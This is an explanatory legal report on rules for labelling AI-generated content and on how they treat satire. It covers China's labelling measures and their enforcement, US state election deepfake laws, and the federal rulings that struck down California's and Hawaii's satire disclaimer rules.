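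On Douyin, the notice is a semi-transparent line in the lower left corner of the video that reads "This work contains AI-generated content", according to Xiong. Kuaishou, a rival service, also puts a notice in the title bar below the video. The social network Rednote warns that it will show unlabelled AI content to fewer people and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations.

### Fiction has a label of its own

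Since May 2026, China has also required labels on fiction in short videos, whether or not AI made them. CCTV News (2026), in *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, reported that video platforms must offer six labels and that nobody can post a short video without choosing one:

- contains fictional or dramatised content
- contains AI-generated content
- contains marketing
- reposted
- personal opinion
- no label needed, which is for recordings of real life and does not appear on the video

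The broadcaster's reporter tested 12 platforms in June, and all but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao required users to make the choice before posting.

A sketch filmed with human actors therefore needs a notice that it is made up, while most other countries would leave viewers to realize that themselves. An AI sketch fits both of the first two labels, and its maker should at least choose the AI one because the 2025 measures separately require that declaration.

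The Cyberspace Administration of China has punished people for not labelling fiction. In July 2026 it named accounts that had staged hardship stories, quarrels between in-laws and heroic rescues without saying they were staged. One group posed as food couriers, with scenes such as a single father making deliveries with his child. The regulator closed some accounts and barred others from posting. Most of its examples appealed to viewers' sympathy and were unlike satire, but the rule applies whether or not a story misleads anyone or asks for money.

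#### Film and television classics

AI parodies of well-known dramas face a separate risk because regulators object to how they alter the originals. In January 2026 the National Radio and Television Administration, which helped issue the labelling measures, began a campaign against "AI-modified" videos of television classics, historical subjects and revolutionary figures. Seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos within a week, according to Xiong.

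In September 2026, the internet regulator also issued a notice naming accounts that had used AI to rework *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, two of China's classic novels, radically changing the characters and adding absurd plots to attract views. The regulator said it punished the accounts for how they treated the stories and did not mention missing labels, so a correctly labeled AI parody could have been punished too.

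OCPL notes that the broadcasting administration runs annual contests for AI-made work and helps produce training programmes with the major platforms. The administration objects to tampering with approved classics, not to AI drama as such, so making a new AI short drama is safer than altering a classic, for example by putting the Monkey King on a motorbike.

### How hard the rules are enforced

Yu reported that by early February 2026, five months after the measures took effect, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion items, and social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Most of what people ask a chatbot for never reaches a social network, so the gap alone is not a sign of evasion.

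In April the authorities summoned and warned the operators of three ByteDance products over labelling failures and ordered them to fix the problems, the technology site DoNews reported. The products were the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng AI, which sells clean copies. DoNews gave no reason beyond failure to carry out the labelling rules, so the case does not show whether selling such copies is acceptable.

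The largest published totals come from wider campaigns:

| Campaign in 2026 | What it covered | Content removed | Accounts punished | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, first phase, from April | All kinds of AI misuse | Over 6 million items | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products dealt with |
| AI misuse, second phase, to September | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 5.61 million items | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps dealt with |
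| Short-video labels, May to July | All six labels, not only AI | Over 241,000 videos | Over 21,000 | Over 1.275 million labels added or corrected |

The first row comes from Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), and the second also appears in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Neither phase has a separate count for missing labels. Hong Kong China News Agency gives a narrower figure of 13,421 accounts punished over false information without an AI label.

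These numbers are large, but OCPL puts daily video uploads in China at more than 130 million. Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat in early June 2026. Labelled AI content is now common in China, but a missing label is weak evidence that a person made the work.

### What critics say, and the official answer

*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* (roughly, "Reviewing and positioning the duty to label AI content"), a legal article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, proposes leaving room for exceptions as the technology develops. It also proposes clearer limits on who must label what and principles for handling wrong labels. It finds that the measures give overlapping duties to different parties, apply uneven standards and provide no remedies, and it points to difficulties in specialist fields.

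The measures require platforms to mark suspected AI content but give its maker no right of appeal, and the standard sets no accuracy that a detector must reach. The lack of an appeal matters most to people who do not use AI. OCPL describes digital artists whose platforms keep marking their work "may contain AI", so some livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. Writers who follow popular templates have the same complaint. Partly edited pictures are especially hard to judge. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly changed. According to OCPL, wrong labels also increase demand for tools that help people avoid labels.

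The regulator has answered some of these concerns. Yu argues that the small text label and the audio rhythm limit interference with reading and listening, and that using simple metadata instead of complex watermarks keeps costs down for smaller platforms. Yu also cites a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which issues guidance for the labelling system. One month after the measures took effect, 76.4% of the internet users surveyed had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. These results do not show whether creators lose viewers or whether artists' work is wrongly labelled.

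Yu promises further guidelines for AI agents and digital humans and says the regulator will study new problems people raise. The article does not mention an exception for art or satire. The case for one is weaker in China than in Europe, because a clean copy is already available and the standard label is brief. An appeal procedure for artists whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated would probably do more good than an exception for artists who use AI.

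### The minister's tax on laughter

Suppose the finance minister in the video is China's and a comedian makes it with a Chinese generator. The downloaded file must have a label on its opening frame and a hidden mark in its metadata. The comedian can ask for a copy without the visible label, but must declare that the video is AI-generated when posting it on Douyin. Douyin reads the hidden mark and tells viewers that AI made the video. The rules exempt neither satire nor personal use, so they apply even if the joke is obvious, and whether or not the comedian earns a living from comedy.

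Requesting a clean copy also leaves a record, because the provider must keep logs for six months. According to OCPL, providers must share labelling information with the authorities. This might worry someone who mocks ministers, though a film student has little reason for concern.

Labelling is the smaller legal problem. Article 6 of the 2022 rules forbids using deep synthesis to make or spread false news, or for activities that other laws prohibit, including those that harm the country's image or disturb economic and social order. A realistic fake announcement of a new tax could violate several of these prohibitions, and the article has no exception for humour. According to OCPL, companies whose tools edit faces or voices must also ensure that the person depicted has given separate consent. A minister is unlikely to give that consent for satire.

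Recent enforcement suggests that a platform that recognised the minister would probably take the clip down, with or without its label. The September 2026 notice included accounts that had put public figures' faces and voices into vulgar dances and kissing scenes for profit, and others that had invented stories about current events. The police also warn, summon and penalise people who use AI to make fake news.

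## How do US states write exceptions for satire and creative work?

Whether a satirist in the US must label AI content depends mostly on the state and how soon the next election is. Most state disclosure laws concern election deepfakes, and they treat satire in three ways. New York exempts it outright, New Mexico exempts it only if it carries a disclaimer, and Minnesota has no exception for it. New York and California also regulate AI-made performers in advertisements, and California has a separate law for companies that run large AI generators.

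### How many states have election laws

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in July 2026. In August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), citing figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 29 were in effect and that courts had permanently blocked the other two, in California and Hawaii. A federal judge has since ruled that Montana cannot enforce its law against a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

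Of the 29 states, Axios lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as banning political deepfakes and the other 26 as requiring a disclosure. MultiState also lists Oregon as banning them, which looks like a mistake. Oregon's 2024 law requires a disclosure, and *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025), which compares 18 state laws, counts Oregon among the states that require one.

Explicit exemptions for satire are common, according to MultiState, and most laws also leave out obvious parody by covering only content realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) likewise reports that states generally permit deepfakes in satire and parody. Creative work in general gets less attention. A Georgia bill would have exempted "works of artistic expression" as well as satire, but the state senate shelved it in March 2024, according to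 the *Tracker* of state bills kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

Four statutes show the range:

| State | Exception for satire | Key wording | What a court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Outright | "materially deceptive media that constitutes satire or parody" | Whether the content is satire |
| New Mexico | Only with a disclaimer | "an advertisement that reasonably constitutes satire or parody" | Whether the disclaimer is there |
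| Minnesota | None | "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it | What a reasonable person would believe |
| Texas | None | "created with the intent to deceive" | What the maker intended |

None of these laws defines satire or parody.

### New York: an outright exemption

Section 14-106 of New York's Election Law requires anyone who distributes a political communication containing "materially deceptive media" to disclose that it has been manipulated. The duty covers individuals as well as campaigns, but only if they know that the media is deceptive, so someone who forwards a fake clip believing it is real does not have to label it. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the original 2024 wording also covered people who "should know", and that legislators narrowed it to "actual knowledge" a few weeks later.

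The state's code, as published by FindLaw, exempts materially deceptive media "that constitutes satire or parody" from the disclosure rule. Satirists do not have to add a disclaimer, register the work or show that viewers understood the joke.

However, the exemption matters only for satire that looks real. To count as materially deceptive, content must have "a high level of authenticity or convincing appearance", in the wording that the New York State Senate reprints, and a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from reality. An obvious joke does not meet this definition, so it needs no exemption.

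A court could read the clause in two ways. If satire means content that no reasonable person would take as fact, the exemption has almost no effect, because the definition already excludes nearly all such content. If satire means content made to ridicule somebody, the exemption covers clips that fool people. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause without effect, which favors the second, broader reading. Under that reading, satirists in New York would have more freedom than those in the EU, where the lighter label is available only if the satire is evident to its audience.

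In practice, speakers first decide for themselves whether the exception applies, and no official has to approve that decision in advance. In May 2026, City & State (2026), a New York political magazine, asked the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor, about a manipulated video that had no disclaimer when Blakeman first posted it. A spokesperson answered that the exception for parody or satire applied. A candidate who disagrees can ask a court to stop the video, and a judge has to decide what satire means only if that happens.

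### New Mexico: satire must carry the disclaimer too

New Mexico's HB 182, signed in March 2024, requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that contain materially deceptive media. Its definition of that term is unusual because it does not require the media to be likely to deceive anyone. It covers media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say, was published without that person's consent, and was produced at least partly by AI. An AI cartoon of a candidate in an obviously fictional scene would therefore qualify if it was published without the candidate's consent.

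The enacted law's clause on satire does not solve this problem, because it provides that a satirical advertisement does not violate the disclaimer rule if it includes the disclaimer. While the bill was before the legislature, an aide to its sponsor, Gail Chasey, told News From The States that it excluded parody and satire from the disclaimer. The news service quoted the exclusion as "an advertisement that reasonably constitutes satire or parody", without the condition that appears in the enacted law.

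New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined the state's HB 182 at the governor's request in a July 2025 opinion, which Ezel's *Does New Mexico's law requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political ads (HB 182)* (2025) reprints. His office observed that, read literally, the satire clause only repeats the disclaimer requirement that applies to every other advertisement. California's AB 2839 also required a disclaimer on satire before a federal court struck it down.

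The opinion found the general disclaimer rule constitutional but the rule for satire "likely unconstitutional on its face". It used a federal appeals court's description of satire as the use of wit to expose something foolish or vicious to criticism. It reasoned that an advertisement that reasonably constitutes satire is by nature unlikely to mislead a reasonable viewer, so a disclaimer would not help prevent deception.

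That reasoning works for the juggling candidate but is weaker for a deadpan video that its maker intends as satire and many viewers believe. The opinion avoids this difficulty by relying on the word "reasonably". A video that misleads reasonable viewers would presumably not qualify as satire, so its maker would still need to include the ordinary disclaimer. On this reading, New Mexico would protect much the same satire as the EU does, but without requiring a label.

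The opinion does not bind courts, and the requirement is still law. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the requirement in August 2026, according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

A separate provision makes it a violation to knowingly distribute unlabelled deceptive media within 90 days of an election. This provision does require that the distributor intend to change how people vote by misleading them, and that the media be reasonably likely to have that effect. A willful first offence is a misdemeanor and a second is a felony. Those who can ask a court to stop the distribution include the person depicted, a candidate harmed by the media and organizations that represent misled voters.

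### Minnesota and Texas: no exception

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in a set period before an election. The deepfake must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the depicted individual really spoke or acted that way. The person spreading it must act without that individual's consent and intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. A first offence can bring up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to 1,000 dollars, or both, and a repeat within five years can bring up to five years in prison.

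Minnesota's law on political deepfakes has no clause on satire, and it prohibits them "with or without disclosure", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A satirist's main protection is that the law covers only realistic deepfakes, which excludes obvious parody. The intent requirement protects satirists less, since people who mock a candidate before an election often want that candidate to lose votes.

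Texas bans a narrower set of videos, in the 30 days before an election. Its definition covers only videos created "with the intent to deceive". A comedian who expected viewers to get the joke had no such intent, even if some were fooled. Prosecutors can rarely prove intent directly, so a jury would usually have to infer it from the video, the caption and the account that posted the video.

The difference matters most for deadpan satire. Minnesota's test depends on how viewers understand the content, so a comedian who misjudges the audience is at risk. An honest misjudgment is not a crime in Texas, where the test is the maker's intent. Neither law mentions satire, but the Texas law in effect protects more of it.

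Minnesota's reasonable-person standard is the more common approach. Larkin found this kind of standard in 13 of the 18 laws in force in January 2025. The standard's advantage is that it excludes obvious jokes without defining satire, so judges don't have to decide whether a clip is funny enough. But it doesn't protect satire that depends on looking real for its first few seconds.

### A candidate's tax on laughter

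Suppose the finance minister is now running for governor. Three weeks before the vote, the comedian posts the AI video about the tax on laughter without the candidate's consent. There are again two versions. The exaggerated one has separate rates for giggles and belly laughs, while the sober one only shows the candidate speaking in front of a flag.

| | Exaggerated, no label | Sober, no label | Sober, with the prescribed label |
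|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Allowed | Allowed if a judge accepts that it is satire | Allowed |
| New Mexico | Breaks the disclaimer rule as written | Breaks the disclaimer rule | Allowed |
| Minnesota | Probably allowed | Possibly a crime | Possibly a crime |

In New York, the exaggerated version probably isn't materially deceptive. If the candidate sued over the sober one, the comedian would point to the account's name, its earlier posts and the absurdity of the tax. The case might depend on whether the judge thinks satire has to be recognizable. If so, the comedian should have labelled the video.

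In New Mexico, the exaggerated video needs a disclaimer if the post counts as an advertisement, because the definition of deceptive media does not depend on how believable the video is. The attorney general's opinion gives the comedian a good defence for this video, but a weaker one for the sober version, which reasonable viewers might believe. The comedian would probably not be guilty of the separate distribution offence in either case, because someone who wants voters to laugh at a candidate does not necessarily intend to mislead them.

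The usual advice to add a label when in doubt is less reliable in Minnesota. A large notice across the picture might persuade a jury that no reasonable person would have believed the video, but the law does not guarantee that. A comedian would be safer exaggerating more or waiting until after the election.

The same sober video would probably be lawful in Texas if the jury believed the comedian. The Texas ban would not apply at all if the comedian posted the video 31 days before the vote. Maryland's ban applies all year, according to Axios, so timing would not matter there.

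Some laws apply only to certain speakers. WashU Law cites California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to state in an advertisement that AI generated or substantially altered it. A comedian who makes a video independently of any committee has no duty under that law, but a committee that paid the comedian to make the same video would have to include the disclaimer. This limit protects most independent satirists without anyone having to judge their work, though it also exempts independent hoaxers.

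### AI performers in advertisements

Section 396-b of New York's General Business Law, the advertising law that took effect in June 2026, penalizes anyone who knowingly uses a "synthetic performer" in an advertisement without a conspicuous disclosure. A synthetic performer is a figure that AI or other software has created to give the impression of a human performance, and that viewers would not recognize as any actual performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

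The law has no exception for satire. A brewery that advertises its beer with an AI-made barman who insults the customers must include a disclosure even if the joke is obvious. The law does exempt advertisements for expressive works, such as films, television programs, documentaries and video games, but only if they use the synthetic performer in a way consistent with its use in the work.

If a video game has an AI-made smuggler as a character, its trailer can show the smuggler without a disclosure. The exception does not cover an AI-made "player" whom the publisher invents to praise the game to the camera, because that figure is not in the game.

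New York's disclosure duty and its exception apply only to advertisements, so the law does not require a film or game to disclose its own synthetic performers. It also exempts audio-only advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

A digital copy of a famous actor is not a synthetic performer under this definition, because viewers would recognize the actor. Whether an advertiser may use the copy depends mainly on consent under other laws. So the advertisement most likely to mislead viewers about a real person can fall outside New York's disclosure rule.

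California adopted a similar requirement in September 2026. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that SB 1050 requires advertisements with synthetic performers to disclose clearly that the performers are AI-generated. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, while the advertising industry opposed it, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". A studio that relies on New York's exception for a film trailer should check California's terms before running the trailer there.

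### California's law on large AI providers

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) regulates companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, so it affects satirists only through the tools they use. Providers must put a hidden mark in every file, offer an optional visible label and, as Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* notes, supply a free detection tool.

If the user wants the visible label, it must identify the content as AI-generated in a way a reasonable person would understand, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either in the file or through a link to a website.

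Because of this division, the law does not need a satire exception. The comedian, like a film student or a fraudster, can decline the visible label for any reason and get a video of the candidate without one. California's act, unlike China's measures, does not require any of them to declare the AI use when posting the video. If the comedian posts it in a state whose election law requires a disclaimer, the comedian must add one, regardless of the generator's settings.

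The act does have an exclusion for entertainment. It does not apply to a product, service, website or app that provides *exclusively* "non-user-generated" video game, television, streaming, movie or interactive experiences. Three cases show how far this goes:

- A streaming service that shows only films it has made or licensed is outside the act, even if AI generated some of the scenes.
- A game that generates scenery for its players is probably outside it too, as long as the players do not create the content themselves.
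- A game with a tool that lets players make and export AI pictures probably loses the exclusion, because some of its content is then user-generated.

The exclusion depends on the service, regardless of a particular work's artistic value. A general video generator with more than a million users must therefore put hidden data in a film student's short, a studio's special effects and a comedian's sketch. Viewers cannot see the data, so it does not interfere with the work.

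It also does not help a viewer who receives the clip from a cousin and does not think to check it. A suspicious viewer could upload the clip to a detection tool, but a provider's tool only has to recognize content from that provider's own system, so the viewer might have to try several. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for compatible origin data in posts and give users a way to see it. If the clip still has that data, the viewer may be able to learn that AI made it without knowing which generator the comedian used.

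## Why did a federal court strike down California's satire rule?

California's AB 2839 allowed realistic satirical deepfakes of candidates near an election only if they carried a large disclaimer. In August 2025, federal judge John A. Mendez ruled that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that it restricted much more political speech than it needed to, and that the disclaimer would spoil the satire.

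### The Harris video

On 26 July 2024 the political commentator Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, who was then running for president. It mixed recordings of her real speeches with an AI copy of her voice. The copied voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", a line quoted in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

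Kohls titled the video a parody. Elon Musk then reposted it on X without saying it was a parody or had been altered. According to Kohls's complaint, it received more than 100 million views. This is context loss, in which a copy spreads without the title or account that showed what it was.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion law for online platforms, AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers. (Rob Bonta is California's attorney general.)

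### What AB 2839 required

The law prohibited people from knowingly distributing election messages with "materially deceptive content", meaning digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It covered media that showed candidates doing or saying something they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered depictions of officials and voting equipment, if they were likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, continued for 60 days afterwards.

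The law applied only to people who acted with "malice", meaning they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That requirement protects people who share a fake by mistake but does little for satirists, who know their content is false.

The rule allowed satire if it carried a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. If the finance minister were running for governor of California and the comedian's video had "TAX ON LAUGHTER" in big letters across the screen, the comedian would have to fit an eleven-word notice on screen in letters at least that big for the whole clip.

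Removing the notice, or knowingly republishing the video without it, also broke the law. Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who had seen the video could sue.

On 2 October 2024 Mendez granted Kohls a preliminary injunction, an order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the case continues. California did not appeal. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who blogs about politics, later joined the case.

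### California's defence

In the *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), filed in March 2025, the California Attorney General accepted that the law regulated speech by its content and therefore had to pass the strictest constitutional test. He argued that it was one of the rare laws that could pass it.

The state's main example of harm was a January 2024 robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The state also cited fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted. A voter who sees a convincing fake just before election day may not have time to learn the truth.

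California argued that the First Amendment does not protect every lie. States can punish fraud and defamation, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had upheld penalties for some lies told for material gain. California argued that a campaign that fakes a rival's confession also gains votes by deception, so the state could punish that too.

The state also said that the ban left most satire alone. The test, borrowed from defamation law, was whether a reasonable person would be fooled, not just whether some people would be. The state argued that nobody would believe a clip with Trump's face on Superman's body, and that reasonable viewers know a *Saturday Night Live* sketch is not a recording of the president.

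California described the disclaimer as a safe harbour for borderline cases, meaning that anyone who included it would not be liable. A satirist confident that viewers would get the joke could leave it off. The state doubted that the disclaimer would weaken the message, because satire usually depends on the audience realising that it is satire.

California's best evidence for requiring a notice on the video itself was Musk's repost. Viewers there were not told that the video was a parody, but they would have seen a notice in the picture.

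The argument for the notice conflicts with another part of the same brief. The state's expert said later corrections don't work because deepfakes are "sticky", meaning that they still influence people who know they are fake. The brief concluded that labelling could not undo the harm. If so, a satire notice would not undo it either, although it could still prevent some viewers from believing the video.

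### The ruling of August 2025

Mendez decided the case by summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained its reasoning in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (29 August 2025).

#### The law depended on what people said

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out false depictions of candidates, officials and voting equipment.

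Mendez found that the law also discriminated by viewpoint, since it covered only content that could harm a candidate or reduce confidence in an election result. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal, but one of the same candidate rescuing a child would not be. The law also treated speakers differently, for example by letting candidates publish labelled deepfakes of themselves.

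California could have avoided this problem by restricting only speech that the First Amendment traditionally leaves unprotected, such as fraud and defamation, but Mendez held that AB 2839 went much further. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or was injured, while AB 2839 required only that harm was "reasonably likely". Defamation law protects reputation, but AB 2839 also protected "electoral prospects". In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had already held that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies.

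#### Strict scrutiny

Content-based restrictions on political speech must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

California passed the first half of the test. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections, citing the New Hampshire robocall and research on voters. The law failed the second half because he thought the state had less restrictive options. Most of them would leave the comedian's video alone:

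| Less restrictive option | What it would mean for the candidate's tax on laughter |
|---|---|
| Rely on existing law, such as defamation, privacy and copyright | The candidate could sue, but would have to prove the elements of one of those claims |
| Cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation | The video would almost certainly be legal |
| Cover only false facts about when, where or how to vote | The video would be legal |
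| Let only candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods sue | Viewers and rival campaigns could not sue |
| Use fact-checking, public education and other replies | The video would stay up, and others could point out that it is fake |

The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The satirists' expert said that Community Notes, which X users add to misleading posts, and X's chatbot Grok already counter deepfakes at scale. Mendez sided with the satirists because the state had to prove that these alternatives would fail and had not tried them.

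That result depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. The evidence does not show that a note would reach most viewers before they vote, or that it would follow a clip into a private chat. The state's evidence also had gaps. In a brief on the companion law, the satirists' lawyers noted that California's own expert had described research on how political deepfakes affect viewers as limited.

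#### Did the law cover satire at all?

California said AB 2839 did not cover the plaintiffs' jokes. But earlier in the case it had said a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real. When Mendez asked at the final hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

Mendez concluded that the law did cover much digital parody, because parody imitates its target. He wrote that content only had to appear authentic "in some respect" to be covered. That reading stretches the statute, whose test was whether a reasonable person would take the content for an authentic record. The state's narrower reading fits the words better, but satirists could hardly rely on it when the state would not apply it to the video that started the dispute.

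The state's silence also supported a separate ruling that the law was unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell what it prohibited. Mendez gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's electoral prospects.

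#### The disclaimer as compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech the government forces someone to make. California argued that the notice was optional and that courts should judge it by exacting scrutiny, a somewhat easier test they use for campaign finance disclosure rules. Under that test, a rule must reasonably fit an important interest but need not be the least restrictive option.

Mendez rejected both points. He reasoned that any satirist who feared a lawsuit would feel forced to add the notice. He found campaign-finance rules a poor comparison because satire is creative work, and a notice inside it changes the work. He also relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that even a requirement to disclose plain facts faces strict scrutiny outside commercial speech.

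The size rule made the problem worse because, in many videos, the notice would have filled the whole screen. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a health warning that took up only 20% of an advertisement. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," a line that other courts and campaigners have since repeated.

The judge gave no evidence about audiences for this and did not discuss Musk's repost. He therefore did not answer California's strongest practical argument, though under strict scrutiny the state would still have had to show that no less restrictive measure could deal with reposts.

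#### Cutting out the size rule

California asked Mendez to sever the size rule, which means removing it and keeping the rest of the disclaimer. Courts can sometimes do this, but he refused. The ban on other deceptive content had failed, so the remaining rule would have required notices on satire but not on malicious fakes, and he saw no reason for the state to give labelling satire priority.

#### Who the ruling protects

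The order permanently bars Bonta and California's secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. It does not formally protect other satirists, although they could rely on the same reasoning. It also does not directly bind private citizens, whom the law allowed to sue, but a judge hearing such a suit would probably take the ruling seriously.

### Why the companion law fell

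The court also struck down AB 2655 in August 2025, but not on free-speech grounds. That law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to give users a way to report it. Unlike AB 2839, it exempted satire and parody without requiring a disclaimer.

Mendez held that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, overrides AB 2655. Section 230 bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, and he reasoned that labeling a post is similar to editing it. He blocked enforcement against X and the video platform Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, so he did not need to rule on the satirists' free-speech claims against it.

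The exemption for satire would have been hard to use. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents the challengers, says in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that Rumble's staff review posts by hand while users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day. The staff would have had 36 hours to decide whether a reported clip was satire. Rumble could have been sued for leaving up the wrong clip, but the law set no penalty for removing too much.

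California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, so it will not decide whether a satire disclaimer is constitutional unless the judges go beyond Section 230 and reach the free-speech arguments. Even then, they would be considering labels that platforms add, not a notice that satirists must put in their own work. If California wins, its promise not to enforce the law ends.

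After the two August rulings, a state that requires satirists to label their work faces strict scrutiny, and one that requires platforms to add the label faces a Section 230 challenge. Platforms might also use Section 230 to challenge a California rule, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires them to show users the origin data in a post. Platforms can still add labels voluntarily. MediaPost reported that the Harris video was still on YouTube, marked as parody and as "altered or synthetic content".

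### Lawsuits in other states

#### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 did not mention satire. It prohibited anyone from recklessly distributing realistic deepfake advertisements about candidates or ballot questions in election years without a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the maker had altered existing media, the disclaimer also had to identify the source of the originals.

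The Babylon Bee challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels". The state replied that the law did not cover satire, because no reasonable person would believe it.

Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). People had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, and fact-checkers had checked them. Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, and applied strict scrutiny. The Federalist's *In a big win for free speech judge blocks hawaii law* (2026) reports that Park also repeated Mendez's line about killing the joke. Park ruled on 30 January 2026, three days before the law was due to apply to that year's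 elections.

#### Montana and Minnesota

The Montana ruling of September 2026 came from a dispute over a political mailer and also rested on the First Amendment (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*).

Minnesota's law has been harder to challenge. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued over it in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law while the case continued. She held that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient legal stake to sue) because he labelled his videos as parody and the law covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe. She also found that Franson had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. X brought its own challenge in April 2025.

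The Hawaii and Minnesota decisions show that a satirist's ability to sue can depend on whether they already use a label. Kohls could not sue in Minnesota partly because he had added one voluntarily, while O'Brien could sue in Hawaii because she refused to use one.

#### New Mexico

The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico on 11 August 2026 over the state's disclaimer rule for satirical advertisements. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* (2026) says the rule applies all year and carries fines of up to $20,000.

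The website had recently posted a parody travel advertisement for the state featuring an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice who was on the November ballot. According to The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026), the fake justice says the court rules against any "amendment that lets people do things".

In its request for an injunction, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) cites the California and Hawaii rulings and the state attorney general's opinion against the rule. They support the same result for different reasons. The attorney general reasoned that satire is unlikely to mislead reasonable viewers, while Mendez and Park accepted that it sometimes misleads people and protected it anyway. Their reasoning gives much more protection than the attorney general's to the sober version of the tax on laughter, which some viewers would believe.

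### Could a smaller label survive?

The trial courts in California and Hawaii both ruled that satire made with AI gets full First Amendment protection even if some people believe it, and that a state cannot save a ban on deceptive election content by exempting satire that carries a large, permanent disclaimer. Other courts do not have to follow these rulings. California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, while New Mexico and Minnesota are in other circuits.

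A smaller notice would address only part of Mendez's objection. It would be less of a burden because it would no longer fill the screen, but it would still be compelled speech in a political work. Under his reasoning, the state would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, which would require better evidence than California had that fact-checks and voluntary labels fail.

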